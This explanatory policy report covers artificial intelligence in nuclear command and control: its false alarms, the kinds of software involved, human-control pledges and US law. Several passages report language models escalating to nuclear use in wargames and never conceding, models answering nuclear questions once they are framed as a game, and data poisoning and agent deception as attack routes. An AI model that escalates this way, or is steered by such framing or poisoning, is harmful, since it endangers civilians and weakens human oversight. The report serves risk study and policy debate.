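# Governing Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Systems: Standards, Cooperation between States and the Role of Scientists

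## What are nuclear command systems, and where does AI enter them?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, send the order, and stop anyone from using the weapons without an order. It includes satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, software, written procedures and the people who follow them. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term that covers both programs that follow rules an engineer wrote and programs that learn from data. Programs that learn have improved so quickly that governments now have to decide how much NC3 work to give them.

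Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the first five as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council and are known as the P5. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons for states that join it, but none of the nine has joined. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. None of these treaties mentions AI.

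### Authority and the means of exercising it

Nuclear command and control (NC2), the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, is often confused with nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), which is broader. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reproduces the Pentagon's definition of NC3 as the "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and personnel" that allow a president's direction to take effect. When a president orders a strike, the order is an exercise of NC2, while the telephone, the codes and the officer who answers are part of NC3. The difference matters for AI because a promise that only a human will decide on nuclear use covers NC2 but leaves open what software may do in the parts of NC3 that inform the decision and carry it out.

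The Pentagon gives NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces (which includes preventing unauthorised use) and managing them day to day. All five are subject to what American officials call the "always/never" requirement, which is that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. These two demands are in tension, because every extra lock or check that guards against an unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one.

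The American system grew piece by piece over seven decades, without an overall design. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it contains some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is now replacing many of them, which creates the main opportunity to introduce AI, because analogue equipment is giving way to digital networks that can run modern software.

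### From a missile launch to an order

The American chain of command is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how it would handle a hypothetical Russian first strike.

Infrared satellites would detect a missile attack first, from the heat of the engines, within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines burn out, large ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would track the missiles. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so a glint of sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not show up on radar. American procedure therefore requires confirmation from at least two kinds of sensor, a rule called dual phenomenology, though a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president.

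Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, assess whether the signals indicate an attack. They do not control the missiles that would be launched in response. During the Cold War, the United States kept the organisations that detected attacks separate from those that would launch strikes, to make an automatic response less likely.

If the warning appears credible, a series of secure conferences begins. They connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command centre in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The participants follow a script as they assess the data in the early conferences, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference and oversee the sending of orders in a final one.

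Only the US president can authorise the use of the country's nuclear weapons. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes printed on a card. He can choose a prepared option or ask for one adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, then turns his choice into a short encrypted order called an Emergency Action Message. It sends the message simultaneously by radio, protected satellites, and aircraft that trail long wire antennas to transmit very low frequency signals to submerged submarines.

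Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act independently before a weapon can be used, and most American weapons also carry an electronic lock, the permissive action link, that opens only with the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but a land-based missile cannot be stopped once it has left its silo.

All this has to happen in very little time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at a few minutes in some cases for an attack by submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. Part of that time goes to detecting and confirming the attack and holding the first conferences, and more is needed to send the order and launch. There is no official figure for how long the president would have left to decide, but Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

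That deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land, mainly to avoid losing the missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate hours later. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosion, or ride out the whole attack, and its plans contain elements of all three. The short decision time, which is the usual argument for bringing faster software into NC3, therefore results partly from missile flight times and partly from policy.

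Other states arrange the chain of command differently. Chinese nuclear orders would most likely pass straight from the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint commanders, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In India, only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. British submarines carry letters with the prime minister's instructions to the captain in case all communications fail.

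### Three false alarms and the Perimeter system

Both American and Soviet warning systems have raised false alarms. In 1979, a training tape at NORAD made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a missile attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but did not go on to convene a missile attack conference. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. According to Hays, both incidents put American nuclear forces on heightened alert, and the Pentagon responded with guidance to check any warning against two independent sources that use different physical principles.

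In the best-known case, in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The American alarms arose inside the warning system itself and showed that it needed to be more reliable and have stronger backups. The Soviet software instead misclassified a real signal, which is closer to the kind of mistake a learning program makes.

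The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, the closest known thing to an automatic command system. Western writers call it the Dead Hand. It entered service in the mid-1980s so that the country could retaliate even if a strike killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), planners considered full automation but settled on a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could act if three conditions held: the leaders had activated the system in a crisis, the crew had lost contact with them, and sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The crew would then fire command rockets, which would cross the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. The United States had its own command rockets from the 1960s, but without the sensors. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but how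 it works today is secret.

### Kinds of software, and the steps where they work

Perimeter's three conditions are an example of rule-based automation, in which an engineer specifies in advance what the machine does with each input. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can trace why. This is the oldest kind of software in NC3. Radar networks used it in the 1950s to filter cluttered signals, and warning satellites used it in the 1970s to pick out missile plumes against the background. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that still use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Expert systems, which apply specialist knowledge through a set of rules, are closely related.

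In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing its rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. It can then recognise patterns too complicated to write down as rules, but even the designers of a large network cannot fully explain a particular answer. Machine learning is now used at the warning end of the chain. NORAD uses a program named Pathfinder to merge data, previously held in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with learning algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and the US military is exploring others that would distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight, which caused the 1983 false alarm. Outside of warning systems, the most common use is predicting when equipment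 will fail.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a form of machine learning. They learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, which enables them to summarise, translate, answer questions and draft plans. In nuclear command, their most obvious use would be between warning and decision. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a frontier model could merge intelligence reports faster than people can, or advise a president that a certain target no longer needs striking. These are proposals, and no government has announced that it uses a language model in a nuclear decision conference. However, the Pentagon said in December 2024 that it would run pilot projects with generative AI in areas that include command and control and decision support. A month later, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000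 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models on subjects including nuclear weapons security.

An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps to reach a goal. The most likely early use in NC3 is defending and repairing networks, where an attack may unfold faster than a human operator can respond. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing autonomous agents to defend critical military networks, though not NC3 specifically, and Hays suggests that similar tools could reroute nuclear communications around jamming. Vaddi imagines a president making a single decision to approve a broad strike option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and hit targets on their own. He is thinking some thirty years ahead, and adds that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now.

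AI is still only an idea at the last stage of the command chain, where crews authenticate orders and unlock weapons. It might detect a forged message, but the locks exist partly to slow people down, and software built for speed would work against that purpose. No government says it lets a machine-learning system authorise or launch a nuclear weapon, and several have pledged that humans will keep making that decision.

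### What is publicly known in 2026

American observers differ on how fast the United States is integrating AI into nuclear command. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and Mishra and Reiner read the change as a sign of growing momentum. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), say instead that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work continues on protecting NC3 against cyberattack. Both accounts can be true, since commanders can say they want AI while the Pentagon puts more of its effort into other uses. According to Hays, Strategic Command has begun to explore AI, but the United States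 has made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision points of NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* expects AI to appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

Most of the evidence on China comes from technical journals, contracts and press reports. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 mentions building up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but does not specify what software they use. Saalman finds that as early as 2015 a state missile manufacturer began work on recognising targets by combining data from several radars using deep learning, a form of machine learning with many-layered networks. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic gliders. Much else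 in Saalman's survey is inferred from what a weapon would need. She writes, for example, that certain Chinese bombers "may have" automated decision aids, and that AI "would" help a missile hit a moving ship. Together, these sources are good evidence of China's interest and ability, but weak evidence that any such system is in service. Saalman found no discussion of AI in relation to China's submarine-launched missiles.

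Russia's use of AI in nuclear command is harder still to assess. Its two most discussed systems are weaker evidence of such use than people often assume. Perimeter, as built in the 1980s, needed no machine learning. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is a delivery vehicle rather than a command system. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear arms, told ChinaTalk that American worries about Poseidon include accidental use and escalation. It is not publicly known whether Russia has put machine learning into its warning satellites, radars or command posts.

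India's government says even less than China's about the subject. A 2022 report on military AI by its defence production department covers topics from logistics to autonomous weapons but never uses the word "nuclear".

Secrecy also covers much of the American system. The Pentagon's rules for certifying nuclear command equipment are classified, as are official information about alert levels and all details of modern weapon locks. An outsider can learn that a program such as Pathfinder exists, but may not be able to find out how much weight a duty officer gives its output during an alarm.

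### Conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions

Much of the AI that could influence a nuclear decision lies outside NC3. Leaders form their view of a crisis from ordinary military intelligence long before any missile is launched, and AI is already used daily in that intelligence work. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applies AI to surveillance data to find objects of interest faster. A larger programme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services through AI-assisted analysis. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. If such a program wrongly identified a column of trucks as mobile nuclear launchers leaving their garages, the finding would reach the president's advisers in a briefing, even though nobody would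 have tested the program to nuclear standards.

Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment. The satellites that would carry an American nuclear order mostly carry conventional traffic. For missile warning, the Pentagon is adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites to the few expensive ones it has certified for nuclear use. Hays asks how officers should weigh data from the uncertified sensors, particularly once AI merges both streams into a single picture.

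Specialists disagree about what to restrict. McGuire, who helped to prepare the American policy on human control, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He argues that AI belongs throughout the system because it will greatly improve detection and warning, and that the restriction should apply to the decision to use the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* places the danger earlier, in the false confidence that AI in NC3 "and beyond" may give leaders about the information in front of them. McGuire's restriction has the advantage that a government can state it in one sentence, but it would not have helped with any of the three false alarms, because the fault was in the warning and the decision stayed with people throughout.

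## Which failures would a framework have to prevent?

A rule against automated launch would prevent the failure that people fear most and that no government says it wants. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, considers that failure well understood and relatively easy to forbid. In his 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, he worries more about software that is not connected to a launch system. For example, a vision program might label an object in a satellite image, a language model might summarise the report, and an analyst might copy the summary into an assessment. When the president hears it, nobody in the room may know that AI shaped it. If one program makes an error, the next processes it as fact, and in a crisis there may be no time to trace the claim to its source.

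Shanahan (2026) returned to this argument a year later in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, saying that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes "what commanders believe to be true" and acts in the world on people's behalf. He distinguished automation bias, or placing too much confidence in a machine's output, from "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious and potentially more dangerous. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and the term suggests a lasting condition. An officer with automation bias accepts a wrong answer even though better evidence is available. If the officer knows the situation almost entirely through AI summaries, there is no better evidence, and the officer can only check one summary against another.

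The closest public example comes from conventional intelligence. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had come within minutes of boarding a Chinese ship because of a language model's mistake. According to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai's retelling (*米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a model that combined classified intercepts with material from the internet. The model wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear material. Aircraft with armed troops had already taken off when officials seeking further confirmation discovered that the intelligence was false. One person involved said that the operation could have started a war with China. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) criticizes the technology industry for overlooking this incident because it is preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays.

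A human commander had the final say throughout, but that alone would not have stopped the boarding. It was stopped because someone looked for evidence from outside the model just in time.

### Wrong answers on unfamiliar data

A program that learns from examples works best on cases that resemble them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025) describes a targeting model that learns to recognise vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in a desert. Nuclear warning is an extreme version of this problem because nobody has ever recorded a large missile attack, so engineers have to train their programs on test launches, simulations and years of peacetime data. A real attack could look different from all of these, and so could a new kind of false alarm.

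Older software has the same weakness, as the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983 showed. But when a rule-based program fails, an engineer can find the faulty rule. With a learned program, the engineer can add the new case to the training data but may still not know which other unusual cases the program gets wrong. Many such programs also give no sign when an input is unlike the data they were trained on. They return an answer for any input, and a language model's false answers read as fluently as its true ones.

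Because real attacks hardly ever happen, almost every alarm will be false, even if the detector is very accurate. Operators therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm, and equally good reason to trust the system during the long periods without one.

### Automation bias and its opposite

People have died because operators trusted machines too much and because they trusted them too little. In 2003, when established practice was to leave American Patriot air-defence missile systems on their automatic settings, failures in their automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By one account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

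In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily the public follows a machine's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

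Willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with knowledge of the technology. The researchers estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round also switched more often than those with a perfect score (more than 25% of the time, compared with 18%). These rates measure reliance rather than error, because some of the advice was correct.

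Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measure error more directly. In 2025 they set the same task for 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

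The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain it, but the experiment cannot prove that. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials. That figure counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, and the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right. This makes it hard to tell whether distrust is the bigger problem.

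Neither experiment resembles a missile warning, because the participants could see the aircraft for themselves, whereas a duty officer sees an incoming missile only through sensors and software. The design also left out the form of automation bias in which an operator does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. More accurate software will not necessarily reduce automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more of it when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning program's first serious mistake would therefore be hardest to catch after the program had been right for ten years.

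### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the time leaders have to make a decision. An enemy who uses it to plan and strike faster leaves less time to respond, and commanders may come to expect answers at the speed of their software. If a program collects more information than anyone can read in the time available, a leader must depend on whatever it puts at the top. Slovic and Lin warn of this overload in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) and argue that AI could amplify the blind spots people already have in a crisis. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, adds in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders may receive a ready-made list of responses that leaves out the more creative ones.

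Conventional operations show how much AI can speed up targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had required more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every minute and a half, although many people were working in parallel.

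Accounts differ on how well this worked. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* notes that both supporters and critics of the president called the bombing campaign "exquisite" for the precision of its intelligence. But one strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

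Some of these accounts could be true together. Software can process an old record as designed, a person can approve the result, and the target can still be a school. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures, and training individual officers to be more sceptical will not remove it. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations fits Minab.

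### Intrusion and poisoned data

An attacker may be able to mislead a learning program without controlling it, by changing the data it learns from. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts altered examples into the training data so that the program learns to treat a particular pattern as harmless, or as a missile. The program then performs normally in every test that does not contain the pattern. An attacker can also feed false signals to the program's sensors while it is running, without altering the program itself.

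Attackers can also target people. Shanahan's 2025 article describes fabricated audio or video of political and military leaders, and disinformation written by language models to distort the indicators that warn of an attack. A faked speech that arrives together with a false radar track can look like independent confirmation of it.

AI is also making ordinary break-ins to computer networks easier. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the newest models could take over a hardened simulated company network without human help, although nobody was actively defending it. On 22 June that year, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models were only months away from doing catastrophic damage to companies and governments, as Toyo Keizai reports. Nuclear networks are more isolated than a company's, so neither the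 test nor the warning shows that an attacker could get into one. But isolation protects a network less when its data come from outside, as in an early-warning program that merges hundreds of military and commercial sources. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) put new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces first among the risks that commercial technology is creating.

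Agents would give intruders another way in, because an intruder who deceives an agent can use whatever access it has. Shanahan warns that it is much harder to enforce prohibitions on an advanced agent than to direct it towards a task.

### Rival systems that react to each other

Two opposing states' programs can each work as intended and still produce a crisis together. Suppose one state's software detects unusual activity at an enemy base and recommends moving mobile missiles out of their garages. The other state's software classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert, which the first program then treats as further evidence of a threat. Officers on both sides see a rising threat, and neither side can tell how much of it is a reaction to its own moves.

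There is no public record of such a spiral between nuclear-armed states, so researchers have turned to games played by language models. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China crisis game.

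In the best-known game, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against each other at King's College London: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew that it was unintended.

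In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on the battlefield. News reports often describe this figure as the share of games in which the models escalated. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule then raised to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

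GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features. Even so, testing the model only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was in the games that had them.

The rules of the game partly explain the result. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game, so escalating was often the way to win. A real leader who uses a nuclear weapon gets no such reward for taking the more extreme action.

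*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and reported very different numbers. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied the country and the wording. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. With nuclear threats included, the share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

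The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks because the first is a share of single answers and the second a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with both players choosing each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the rules, the models and the situations.

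For anyone who would use a model as an adviser, its inconsistency may matter more than its average. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, but a difference that comes from language is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons and could win by using them. Some recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear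 use, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in a game.

A single change of deadline, language or framing in experiments like these is enough to disprove a claim that a model is reliably cautious, but the experiments cannot show how often a government would go to war on a model's advice. In Payne's games, the model's choices took effect without human review. A human adviser would ask where a recommendation came from and compare it with other reports, then might reject it, or might accept it because the hour was late and the answer sounded sure. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their questions, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent than the models. The models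 in all these studies are also no longer the newest.

### The fear of losing the ability to retaliate

An enemy cannot find all of a state's submarines and mobile launchers, so the state can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This second-strike capability gives its leaders a reason to wait. AI threatens it by combining many weak clues, such as satellite images, intercepted signals and underwater sound, to estimate where each weapon is. If a state believes that its rival can do this, it has reason to fire its weapons before it loses them, keep them on higher alert, or let lower-ranking commanders launch them. It also has reason to build more weapons in quieter times.

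No public evidence shows that any state can continuously track another's submarines or all its mobile launchers. ChinaTalk lists the use of AI to make oceans transparent as a future capability. An attacker would also need extraordinary confidence in the software. Nikita Lalwani, speaking with Sam Winter-Levy on the podcast 80,000 Hours, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even if a program had a 99% chance of finding each of 100 launchers, and each search was independent, it would have a 63% chance of missing at least one.

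On the same figures, however, the state under attack could expect to have a single launcher left. A capability that is too unreliable for an attacker to use can therefore still frighten the state it is aimed at. Shanahan goes further and argues that the belief that a rival is automating its nuclear command could be destabilising, whether or not it is true.

The New Republic describes a related danger in "left of launch" operations, which try to stop a missile before it is fired. Drawing on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, it argues that the US military is building AI into the systems that predict a launch and the means of preventing one. This would move the critical judgement earlier. Officers can check a report of a missile in flight against a second kind of sensor, but no radar can confirm that an enemy intends to launch. If the prediction is wrong, a preventive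 strike could provoke a nuclear attack.

### What AI could improve

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) says that most writing on the subject is negative. He considers the concerns well founded but says they cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. He later wrote with Slovic about the danger of overload. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a sceptical piece from AI Frontiers, places the danger with people rather than machines. Slovic and Lin might accept much of that, since their own argument is about what AI does to human judgement.

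The strongest case for AI in NC3 is in early warning, where it could filter out more false signals and detect a faint launch sooner. But setting a given program to miss fewer real attacks will usually produce more false alarms. Only a program that distinguishes real attacks from false signals more accurately can reduce both errors, and that improvement is hard to demonstrate because real examples are scarce.

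Better warning could give leaders more time. If software merges the sensor reports in one minute instead of four, the president gains three minutes, provided that nobody uses them to speed up the launch procedure. Confidence in the country's own forces can give leaders far more time than faster processing. A leader who is sure that the submarines will survive and that communications will still work after an attack has less reason to act on a warning at all. Shaw and colleagues list better confidence in warning and more resilient deterrence among the opportunities.

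Cyber defence is one of the more valuable uses of AI because it helps to keep communications working. The agencies that issued the warning in June 2026 also urged companies to build AI into their own security. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see opportunities as well as risks in bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command, but Scharre spoke against relying on it more for NC3 decision-making in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. The two positions are compatible because using AI to find flaws in a network is different from using it to judge whether an attack is under way.

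Shanahan similarly sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead safety and security, but thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. Surveillance is harder to classify. A program that spots a rival's mobile launchers leaving their garages gives a state earlier warning of an attack, but it also gives the rival reason to fear that its launchers would not survive one.

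## What does human control mean, and how could it be made checkable?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different parts of the chain from warning to launch. The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a 2022 joint statement to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy that year used the same phrase and applied it to decisions both to start and to stop using the weapons.

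"Informing" covers the satellites, analysts and briefings behind a decision, and "executing" covers the crews who carry it out. "Critical" is harder to interpret because none of the three governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether merging radar data, for instance, is one of them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* criticizes the American commitment of 2022 for not mentioning AI systems that give advice. That is correct, but a system that advises a president on a nuclear strike surely informs his decision.

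India has made a narrower commitment, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 19 October 2026 its delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that this decision "should be taken by humans" (News India Times, 2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", which is more than the Indian government had said before. China's joint statement with the United States on human control in November 2024 also covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

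Russia's position is vaguer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as states that have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) found that all of the P5, including Russia, accept the idea of keeping "humans-in-the-loop", but that it is unclear how far they agree on what it means. This finding is based on reviews of each country's literature and confidential workshops with experts, which are weaker evidence than an official pledge.

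The remaining nuclear-armed states have said less. Pakistan has called since 2013 for a ban on weapons that choose their targets without human control, but that campaign is mainly about conventional weapons. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it makes no promises about them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces goes in the opposite direction, providing for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law leaves open whether a machine would launch that strike or officers would act on orders they already had.

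The wording would matter if a president ordered a strike because he believed a language model's false report. He would have kept a promise that requires human control only over the decision. The broader 2022 formula would also have required a person to take part in producing the report, but an analyst who pasted the model's summary into a briefing might be enough. The formula therefore covers the step where the error arose but sets no standard for what people must do there.

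That gap is becoming more important. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. Kimball warns that the speed AI adds could weaken human oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them.

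### What American law requires

The Pentagon repeated in February 2026 that a human would stay in the loop on the use of nuclear weapons. But a department can change its own policy, and Congress has begun to write limits into law. The first such limit was section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command.

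In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress first says it expects AI to strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and improve the computer models used to maintain warheads. It then declares that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

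A positive human action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, before the process can continue. The principle rules out an arrangement in which missiles launch unless somebody objects. But it applies to carrying out a decision the president has already made, and the section has no equivalent of the word "informing" in the 2022 formula. Encode therefore reads it as allowing AI in early warning while final authorisation stays with humans. The section contains no test, deadline or duty to report, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it.

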